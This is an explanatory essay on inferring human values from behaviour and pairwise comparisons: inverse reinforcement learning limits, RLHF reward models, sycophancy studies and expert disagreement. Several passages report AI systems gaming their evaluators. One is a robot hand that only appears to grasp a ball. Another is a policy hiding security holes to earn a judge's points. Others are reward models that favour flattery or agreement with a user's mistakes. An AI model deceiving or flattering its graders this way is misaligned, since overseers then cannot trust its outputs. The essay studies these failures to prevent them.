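Here *V*\*(*R*) is the expected total reward under the best policy for *R*, and *V*^π(*R*) is the expected total reward under the machine's policy. They apply a theorem by Everitt and others, which states that for every policy there is some reward function on which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

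A single decision about ventilation shows where the half comes from. Let rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. Suppose the machine ventilates with probability *q*. If ventilating is worth 1 and declining is worth −1, its regret is 2(1 − *q*). If the values are reversed, its regret is 2*q*. At least one of these is always 1 or more, so the machine can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a regret of 1, half the maximum, in both cases. This is a worst case over all conceivable goals. No doctor has most of these goals, but the machine cannot rule them out from behaviour alone.

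### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out the anti-greedy doctor, even though that explanation seems needlessly contorted.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. If a planner and reward function fit the doctor, applying the planner to the reward function produces the doctor's policy. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three simple explanations come very close to this minimum, because a programmer can build each of them from the policy by adding a few lines. The indifferent planner, for instance, needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward.

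This holds even if the doctor's brain does contain a set of goals and a somewhat faulty planner. The shortest program for the doctor's policy might then calculate decisions from those goals. But adding a line that declares the reward to be zero turns the same program into an indifferent planner. The doctor's goals are still in the code, but nothing identifies them as goals.

A sensible explanation of the doctor's behavior also has an opposite that fits equally well. If planner *p* and reward *R* produce the doctor's policy, a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then plans as *p* does will produce the same policy from −*R*. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the doctor wants to help patients and mostly succeeds or wants to harm them and mostly fails.

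Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is probably much more complex than the three simple ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it occurs. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, and people disagree about that across cultures, within a culture and even with their own earlier answers.

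This last step is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. The rest also depends on the choice of programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The paper proves its results for languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, as any ordinary language can. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be about as simple.

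### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People do routinely infer one another's goals, and they often agree. When a chess player blunders, for example, nobody thinks the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Such assumptions would rule out the anti-greedy doctor.

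In expert judgement, shared assumptions are least reliable where values are in dispute. Everyone can agree that a doctor who misread a chart made a mistake. But if the consent doctor ventilates a patient with almost no hope of survival, the prognosis doctor may call it an error, while the consent doctor calls it respect for the patient. A developer who programs either description into the planner takes a side in that dispute.

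The most direct way to try to keep the assumptions to a minimum is to model a known bias. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and others considered specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred both the bias and the person's preferences from the same behaviour. This method can correct only for biases that the developer has included.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the danger of assuming the wrong bias. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A program that assumes that people's mistakes are random cannot favour this explanation over the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to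 finish even later. A program that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

False beliefs cause similar trouble. *Data for IRL* gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. A program that assumes they know about it will conclude that something along the long route attracts them. Norms also cause errors, because people often do what is expected of them even when it conflicts with their values. A doctor who declines to ventilate a patient because of hospital policy may disagree with the policy.

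Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead of choosing it in advance. They knew that this was impossible without any assumptions, so they made two. One was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. For the other they tried two versions:

- In the first, the researchers already know what the person wants in some tasks. They train a neural network to imitate how the person turns those known rewards into actions. They then keep the network fixed and search for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in other tasks.
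- In the second, they know none of the rewards but assume that the person is close to optimal. They train the planner and the rewards together while pulling the planner towards optimal behaviour. The pull is necessary because otherwise the program could settle on the reversed reward.

On the ward, the first version might use cases in which everyone agrees on the goal, such as keeping a patient's oxygen within a safe range. The developer could learn from those cases how a doctor tends to misjudge risks, then correct for it in decisions about ventilation. This works only if the doctor misjudges risks in the same way in both kinds of case. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

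They tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Some agents looked only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better. That loss reflects the networks of 2019 and may well have shrunk since, but the method would still need the two assumptions even with better networks.

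A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The optimist's choice is worse, but an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can learn more from it.

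A newer suggestion is that a language model could supply the missing assumptions. Its training text contains a great many human judgements about who made a mistake and who acted on purpose. A current model will readily answer, when asked about the graduate student, that the student underestimated the work. A developer could use such answers to decide which combinations of goals and biases are plausible. This would provide far more detail than any list of biases and would immediately rule out the anti-greedy doctor.

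The suggestion doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the model supplies normative assumptions. Writing is also behaviour, so treating a written explanation as evidence means assuming that writers mostly mean what they write and are mostly right about one another. The model also has to apply their judgements correctly to a specialist whose reasons may never have appeared in print. These assumptions seem reasonable for a missed deadline, but they are much less reasonable for the ventilation of a patient with little hope, because the text will contain both doctors' views and no agreed way to choose between them. Asking the doctor would provide another kind of evidence.

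### How wrong the assumed model can be

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate work this out for the standard models. Inference that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error. Inference that assumes noisy rationality tolerates a wrong value of β, because this only rescales the inferred rewards. If the developer only needs to know which actions are best, it also tolerates almost any pattern of slips, as long as the best action is still the most likely one in every situation. A systematic bias can break this condition by making a worse action the most likely one.

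Other errors, such as a slightly wrong discount factor, can do a lot of damage however small they are. Suppose a reward function gives a bonus of 9,000 for entering some state and a loss of 10,000 for leaving it one step later. For somebody with a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel out, so they have no effect on behaviour and an observer cannot detect them. With a discount factor of 0.89, the loss is worth only 8,900, so entering the state has a net value of 100.

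The same applies to small errors in assumptions about what the person believes, such as a doctor's estimate of a patient's chances of survival. The error in the inferred reward function can reach about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference between two reward functions. At 0.5, the inferred function is nearly unrelated to the true one.

These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward function, but they note that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all their options. Someone who chooses an action 50.1 per cent of the time could easily appear to prefer the alternative, and the mistake would usually matter little. They also cite *Human irrationality*, which tested many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models sometimes caused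 large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

The standard models probably misrepresent how people discount future rewards. They multiply a reward's weight by a constant factor, such as 0.9, for each step of delay, but psychological research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward after *t* steps a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*). This weight falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as time passes.

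Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 and the benefits afterwards give 30. With *k* = 1, the plan looks worthwhile at the start: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising no longer looks worthwhile: −16 + 30/2 = −1.

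Three people with these same rewards could behave differently. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change of mind, buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and so doesn't buy it. An observer who assumed constant discounting might conclude that the naive person likes owning gym memberships.

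Knowing which kind of person someone is would not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that even with unlimited data and a correct model, a machine cannot infer someone's rewards precisely enough to determine what would be best under a different form of discounting. This holds in almost every environment of limited length where people's choices affect what happens next, unless the two forms of discounting agree over the first step. A machine meant to help someone plan consistently, instead of repeating their changes of mind, would therefore need information about their rewards that their behaviour does not reveal.

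### Separating skill from values in radiology

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to learners that see only behaviour. Sometimes there is also evidence about whether a decision turned out to be right, and economists have used such evidence to separate an expert's skill from their values.

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, 2022) studies how radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Some diagnosed it much more often than others. A radiologist might diagnose it more often because of their preferences, such as a greater fear of missing a case, or because they are worse at telling who is ill. Researchers had usually attributed such differences to preferences.

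Two features of the setting helped to separate these explanations. Patients who arrived at the same hospital at similar times were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist's patients should have been about equally ill on average. And some patients whom a radiologist had cleared were diagnosed with pneumonia soon afterwards, which revealed missed cases.

Two invented radiologists show how this works. Each reads X-rays from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia, and each diagnoses 120.

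| | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First radiologist** | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| **Second radiologist** | 60 | 60 | 40 |

A log of the two radiologists' decisions would show that each diagnosed 12 per cent of patients. If they were equally skilled and the second were less worried about missing cases, the second would have diagnosed fewer people. The second's 30 extra missed cases therefore point to a difference in skill. We can infer this without knowing that 100 patients were ill. If both radiologists had the same number of ill patients and made the same number of diagnoses, 30 more missed cases must mean 30 more false alarms.

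How likely a disease must be before a radiologist diagnoses it depends on how bad they consider a missed case compared with a false alarm. Suppose a radiologist is undecided about whether to diagnose pneumonia in a patient who seems to have a one in eight chance of it. The radiologist must regard a missed case as seven times as bad as a false alarm, because a false alarm is seven times as likely. In general, a radiologist who is undecided at probability *p* regards a missed case as (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm.

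A radiologist's rate of diagnosis does not by itself reveal how much worse they consider a missed case than a false alarm, because the rate also depends on skill. Suppose one patient in ten is ill, and two radiologists both consider a missed case 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If one is perfect, they diagnose only the 10 per cent who are ill. If the other cannot read X-rays at all, they should diagnose everybody, which is ten times as many patients, because a one in ten chance of a loss of 12 is worse than a nine in ten chance of a loss of 1.

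Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found evidence of this in the real data. If radiologists had been equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer cases, but in fact they tended to miss more. In the economists' statistical model, differences in skill can explain 39 per cent of the variation in diagnoses. The model also suggests that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, which leads the less skilled ones to diagnose on weaker evidence.

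The evidence about skill depends mainly on the assumptions that patients are assigned randomly enough that no radiologist systematically gets sicker ones, and that missed cases are about equally likely to be discovered whoever missed them. The 39 per cent figure also depends on the mathematical form the economists chose to model how X-rays reveal illness, partly because they could not observe false alarms directly.

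The estimates of values also depend on the assumption that radiologists choose the best point at which to diagnose, given their skill and what they care about. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A radiologist who diagnoses few patients because they overestimate their accuracy would look like one who doesn't much mind missing a case.

Decisions about ventilation rarely provide such evidence. A patient who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one will usually die, so nobody finds out whether they would have survived with it. Even if we could find out, we would only learn how well the doctors predict survival. The consent doctor still wouldn't think it was a mistake to respect a refusal.

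## What a comparison between two answers tells a reward model

A developer who can't learn enough from a doctor's past decisions can ask the doctor to compare pairs of answers instead, including answers about kinds of patients missing from the records.

In practice, developers usually pool comparisons from many people, which causes further problems when those people disagree. The examples below have a single judge.

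### From comparisons to a trained policy

The most common way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians described in 1952. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the difference between two scores determines how often the judge prefers one answer to the other:

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*))

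This is the noisy rationality formula for two options, with the scores already multiplied by β. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent.

RLHF uses the model in three steps:

1. A language model writes at least two answers to each of many prompts, and the judge picks the better answer in each pair.
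2. The developer trains a reward model to give higher scores to the chosen answers. Training minimises the loss −Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)), summed over all the comparisons.
3. The developer trains the policy, which is the language model that will give the advice, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

With natural logarithms, a pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower.

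In the third step, developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those the judge compared. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

average score − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy before this training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number η sets how strongly training favours high scores. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(η*r*(*x*, *y*)), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

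A modest difference in score can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose the original model recommends comfort care in 20 per cent of its answers about a patient, and those answers score 1 point more than the rest. The new policy recommends comfort care 40 per cent of the time with η = 1, and 83 per cent of the time with η = 3.

### What the scores leave open

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 points to every answer about one patient leaves these differences unchanged, so no number of comparisons can rule out such a shift. If an answer about one patient scores 5 and an answer about another scores 2, we can't conclude that the first patient received better advice. The ambiguity is harmless when training the policy, because the extra points multiply the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels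 out.

The size of the gaps between scores does affect the policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling η. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

The gap between two answers' scores measures how consistently the judge prefers one to the other, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. If two answers differ only in that one has a spelling mistake, a doctor might pick the correctly spelled one 99 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 4.6. The same doctor might favour comfort care over ventilation for some patient only 73 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 1. A policy trained on these scores is rewarded more for spelling correctly than for giving the better recommendation.

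Comparisons also leave out the reason for a choice. Suppose a reward model gives a recommendation *a* points for suiting the patient's prognosis and *b* points for suiting the patient's wishes. In the two filled cells of the doctors' table, one recommendation suits both and the other suits neither. If the doctor picks the first 88 per cent of the time, the reward model learns that *a* + *b* = 2. That total fits a doctor who cares only about prognosis, only about wishes, or about both equally.

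A comparison about a patient who is unlikely to survive but wants ventilation would reveal *a* − *b* instead. If the doctor declines ventilation 88 per cent of the time here too, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. So comparisons can separate two reasons if the developer thinks to test both.

A near-even split is harder to interpret. The doctor might compare an answer recommending ventilation, which could give the patient a few more months, with one recommending comfort care at home, and pick each about half the time. The doctor may think the two are equally good, or may be sure that one is better but unable to tell which without another test result.

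A third possibility is that the values can't be ranked. More time alive and a death at home may be good in such different ways that neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a preferential gap. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

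These three situations call for different advice. If the doctor is indifferent, either recommendation is fine. If the doctor is in doubt, the advice should be to order the test. If the values can't be ranked, it may be best to explain both options and let the patient decide. The reward model gives the two recommendations equal scores in all three situations, so training doesn't change their relative frequency. The original language model then determines whether the policy mostly recommends ventilation or mostly comfort care.

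Further comparisons can narrow down the explanations. Philosophers test for indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, recommending ventilation in a quieter room, and the doctor prefers it to ordinary ventilation 99 per cent of the time. If the doctor was indifferent between ordinary ventilation and comfort care, they should now prefer ventilation in the quieter room to comfort care. If they still split evenly between those two, indifference was the wrong explanation.

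No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit that pattern. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts that the doctor will choose the quieter room over ordinary ventilation 81 per cent of the time instead of 99, and will choose it over comfort care 68 per cent of the time instead of 50. A developer who checked for such errors could see that something was wrong. But serious doubt about which treatment is better would produce much the same pattern, so to find the cause the developer would also have to supply the missing test result and ask again.

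Tan and colleagues recommend representations that can leave options unranked, such as a separate score for each value or a range of scores instead of a single number.

### Features that go along with good answers

A reward model can fit a judge's choices without measuring what the judge cared about. Suppose a doctor always picks the more careful of two answers, and the more careful answer is also the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs. A reward model that only counts words will agree with the doctor 80 per cent of the time. If the model can also detect care, but imperfectly, the best fit to the doctor's choices will probably give some weight to both length and care. The policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no more careful.

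Agreement with the user can work in the same way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Their predictions were correct for 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a large preference model trained on the same data.

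No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful answers. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model agreeing with users or flattering them when this makes its answers less accurate.

However, a good answer should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid, as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They examined the same dataset and two others. In the crowdworkers' dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points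 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with judges from five countries.

Much of this preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment judges slightly disfavoured it.

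These results weaken the common explanation that models flatter people because people reward flattery. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, judges who reward agreement for a good reason can still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. If most users in the data are right, agreeing with the user and being correct mostly occur together, like prognosis and wishes in the doctors' table, so the reward model has little evidence about what to do when a user is wrong.

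Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophantic replies became more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and rarer on the rest. On most questions, the reward models therefore favoured replies that corrected the user, but on a substantial minority they favoured replies that repeated the user's mistake.

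Reward models can also exaggerate a slight tendency in the judges' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two contained it. To test how such tendencies had affected reward models, the researchers rewrote answers to add jargon, length, list formatting, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the models' choices with the majority vote of three people.

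The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. On average, the added features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. Some of this difference may come from the test itself, since people notice a feature more easily when little else differs between two answers.

Developers can train the reward model on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. But disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the original models already favoured flattery less than people did and the extra training made them favour it even less.

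Penalising one feature can also push the policy towards another. Singhal and others had found that reward models tend to favour long answers and that policies trained on them become wordy. Building on this, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). But the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

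The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. A likely reason is that caveats take up space, and a reward model may score an answer without them as more confident.

A developer who tested the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers could easily miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. The developer also has to examine the answers the newly trained policy writes and measure features the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed.

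*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more encouraging theoretical result. It proves that a learner can separate the factors a judge intends to reward from those that merely accompany them. The proof assumes a model of how both kinds of factor produce the text. As in inverse reinforcement learning, these assumptions add information that the choices alone do not contain.

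### Judges who see only part of what happened

So far, we have assumed that the judge knows what each answer contains. But a doctor comparing two treatment plans may miss a dangerous drug interaction in one and prefer a plan they would otherwise have rejected.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so people gave it positive feedback. Later work found that language models trained on human feedback could mislead judges who had little time or expertise. A policy might even learn to aim for whatever pleases its grader.

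Lang and Forré propose modelling what the judge believed. If a developer knows the judge thought the hand was holding the ball, the positive feedback is evidence that the judge values grasping, and the developer can then reward real grasps.

Each behaviour is represented by a list of features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the judge cares about it. The judge's feedback is the same sum calculated from the features the judge believes are present.

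Suppose, to simplify one of their examples, that a judge gives a working program 2 points and takes off 5 for a security hole.

| | What the program contains | What the judge believes it contains | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program A** | Works, has a hole | Works | 2 | −3 |
| **Program B** | Works, has a hole | Works, has a hole | −3 | −3 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this judge would prefer A to B more than 99 per cent of the time, though the two are equally bad. An ordinary reward model would learn the 5-point gap, and the policy could gain those points by hiding its holes better. A developer who knows the judge's beliefs can infer from A that working adds 2 points, then from B that a hole subtracts 5, and so correct the score for A to −3, even though the judge never noticed the hole in it.

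This would be impossible without B. If the judge never believes that any program has a hole, the feedback is compatible with any attitude to holes, including liking them. In general, a developer can recover the value of every behaviour if each behaviour's true list of features can be made by adding, subtracting and rescaling the lists that the judge believed in. The judge can therefore be wrong about many cases, as long as their beliefs across all the cases cover every feature that matters. The developer may need fewer cases if they already know something about the judge's values, such as that anyone who likes one feature dislikes another.

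This guarantee assumes that the developer knows what the judge believed, which is hard to establish. The high score for program A might also come from a judge who noticed the hole and didn't mind it. The developer has to decide which explanation is right, just as they must decide whether the prognosis doctor misjudged a patient's chances or thought them too slim. The main theory also assumes that judges give numerical scores, and covers choices between two options only in a special case.

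Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace an exact model of the judge's beliefs if it can represent everything the exact one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building the broader model from the internal features of large AI models but did not test this.

### Whether preferences can represent values

Tan and colleagues argue that even if a judge saw everything and made no mistakes, their preferences would leave out much of what they value.

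A preference conveys only that one option is better than another. Philosophers call evaluative concepts like "better" *thin*. *Thick* concepts, such as "cruel" and "dignified", also describe what they evaluate. If a doctor says that a patient had a dignified death, this is praise, but it also tells us something about how the patient died. Tan and colleagues give beauty, humour and health as other examples of thick concepts.

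The descriptive part matters when a new option appears. Suppose a doctor has preferred certain treatments because they allow patients a dignified death, and a new breathing device then becomes available. The doctor can ask whether a patient using it could still talk to their family or have some privacy. The scores of the old treatments don't include those considerations.

Tan and colleagues also doubt that a developer can add dignity to a reward model as one more measurable feature, because applying such a concept often takes reasoning. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

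A single score also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Preferential gaps are one problem with this assumption. Even when a doctor can weigh a longer life against a peaceful death, the score doesn't record why they gave each its weight. Tan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then combines the evaluations as far as possible, and finally decides.

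Their last objection is that someone who rates how well an answer follows instructions isn't saying what they want for themselves. A doctor might personally like blunt advice but judge a gentler answer to be better for a frightened patient. The doctor is applying a standard that belongs to the role of an adviser.

Tan and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for standards appropriate to an AI system's role instead of trying to satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On their account, a good assistant helps a person make a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. The question the developer asks also matters, because a user can say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories without saying that it should write them.

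A defender of preference learning can accept most of this. Preferences can be evidence about values without being the same thing, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Tan and colleagues themselves describe comparisons as data from which machines learn an approximation of the relevant standards. They also accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. The remaining dispute is about how far a developer can rely on the scores outside the situations in which people made the comparisons.

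The objection about thick concepts is also weaker for a reward model built from a language model, as most now are. Such a model has learned from a great deal of text how people use the word "dignified", so the comparisons only have to pick out a concept that the model already represents. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that language models may approximate many such concepts. Experiments are needed to show how well reward models pick out difficult qualities, such as good writing. The doctor's choices may also fit several concepts equally well, since treatments that preserve dignity may also tend to be less invasive and cheaper.

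Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that preference data has biases which collecting more of it will not remove. The people who agree to judge may differ from the people the system will serve. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first. The records may omit something that influenced the choice, so the reward model attributes its effect to another feature.

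If a doctor picks the first of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, collecting more comparisons will measure that bias more precisely but won't remove it. A developer can cancel it out by showing the answers in random order, but must first suspect that it exists. Using the system can also change a doctor's judgement, because a doctor who reads a model's answers every day may start to treat them as the standard for a good answer.

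Rodemann and colleagues also point out that people's preferences can be circular. Suppose a doctor prefers treatment A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so the reward model represents the doctor as indifferent between the treatments, even though the doctor has a firm preference in each pair. Rodemann and colleagues regard such circles as oversights that an AI system should not copy, because people usually agree, when asked, that their preferences shouldn't be circular.

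They propose that developers start from explicit principles, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A program that applies this rule after every answer can skip any question whose answer follows from earlier ones, and it will never produce a circular ranking. But for the doctor in this example, the ranking depends on which questions come first. If the program asks about A and B and then about B and C, it ranks A first, but if it asks about B and C and then about C and A, it ranks B first. Applying the rule removes the contradiction but doesn't identify which of the three choices was the mistake.

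Principles also need a source. Rodemann and colleagues support their case by comparing two ways of generating text from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. One produced text that more closely resembled human writing. The other scored better on a combined measure of coherence and variety that the researchers had defined in advance. Human evaluators judged the second more coherent by 66 per cent to 34, and more fluent by 59 to 41.

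This is good evidence that resembling human writing is the wrong target. But the researchers established it by asking people which text was better, so the support for their principle came from human preferences. Tan and colleagues similarly think formal theories of moral reasoning can be more precise and systematic than individual judgements, but concede that the theories must ultimately be checked against those judgements. Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that learning from human feedback can be better when the aim is good performance on a well-defined task, such as summarising text.

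Developers can ask an expert for more than one overall choice between two answers. They could ask the doctor which answer is more honest, which is kinder and which is medically safer, train a separate reward model for each question, and adjust how much each model's score counts to suit the situation. Tan and colleagues consider this a reasonable intermediate step for systems with a limited scope.

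*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a related method, in which the reward is a weighted sum of scores for named behaviours. The researchers fitted the weights to choices made by Gemma, a Google language model, guided by the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but its fitted weight was positive, so sycophantic answers earned extra reward. A developer using an ordinary reward model might not have noticed this, but the researchers could read the weight. They refitted the model with a rule that undesirable behaviours could never earn points, which made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

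The method can include only the considerations that somebody has managed to name, so it misses whatever the doctor knows only tacitly.

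## When experts disagree with one another

Suppose a hospital pools comparisons from all its doctors, of whom 60 per cent think like the prognosis doctor and 40 per cent like the consent doctor. For a patient who is unlikely to survive but wants ventilation, 60 per cent of the comparisons favour declining, so the reward model scores declining 0.41 points higher. It would learn the same gap from one hesitant doctor who picked declining 60 per cent of the time. If the policy originally recommended each option equally often, it now recommends declining in 60 per cent of its answers with η = 1, and in 88 per cent with η = 5. At η = 5 it follows the patient's wishes in only 12 per cent of its answers, although 40 per cent of the doctors would have followed them.

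Developers often treat disagreements between doctors as errors that will average out. They are right if the doctors apply the same standard imperfectly, but not if their standards differ.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much psychiatrists agree about the answers AI models give to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote prompts about conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts.

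Three certified psychiatrists then each rated all 360 answers, for a total of 1,080 ratings. Each rating consisted of eight scores from 1 to 5, one for each of eight factors such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each answer. Beforehand, they had spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

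*Inter-rater reliability* measures how far different judges give the same ratings to the same items, corrected for chance. Jafari and colleagues mainly used the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = *V*(answers) / (*V*(answers) + *V*(judges) + *V*(rest))

Here *V*(judges) is the variation due to some judges being stricter than others, and *V*(rest) is everything else, including careless slips and differences over particular answers. An ICC of 1 means the judges agree perfectly. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or above is excellent. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors.

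The factor with the lowest ICC was "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clearly an answer conveys the model's limits and when to seek professional help. Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this factor, which is worse than chance. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement we would expect if the same scores were shuffled at random among judges and answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If one judge gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they always disagree, but shuffled scores would disagree only half the time, so alpha is 1 − 1/0.5 = −1.

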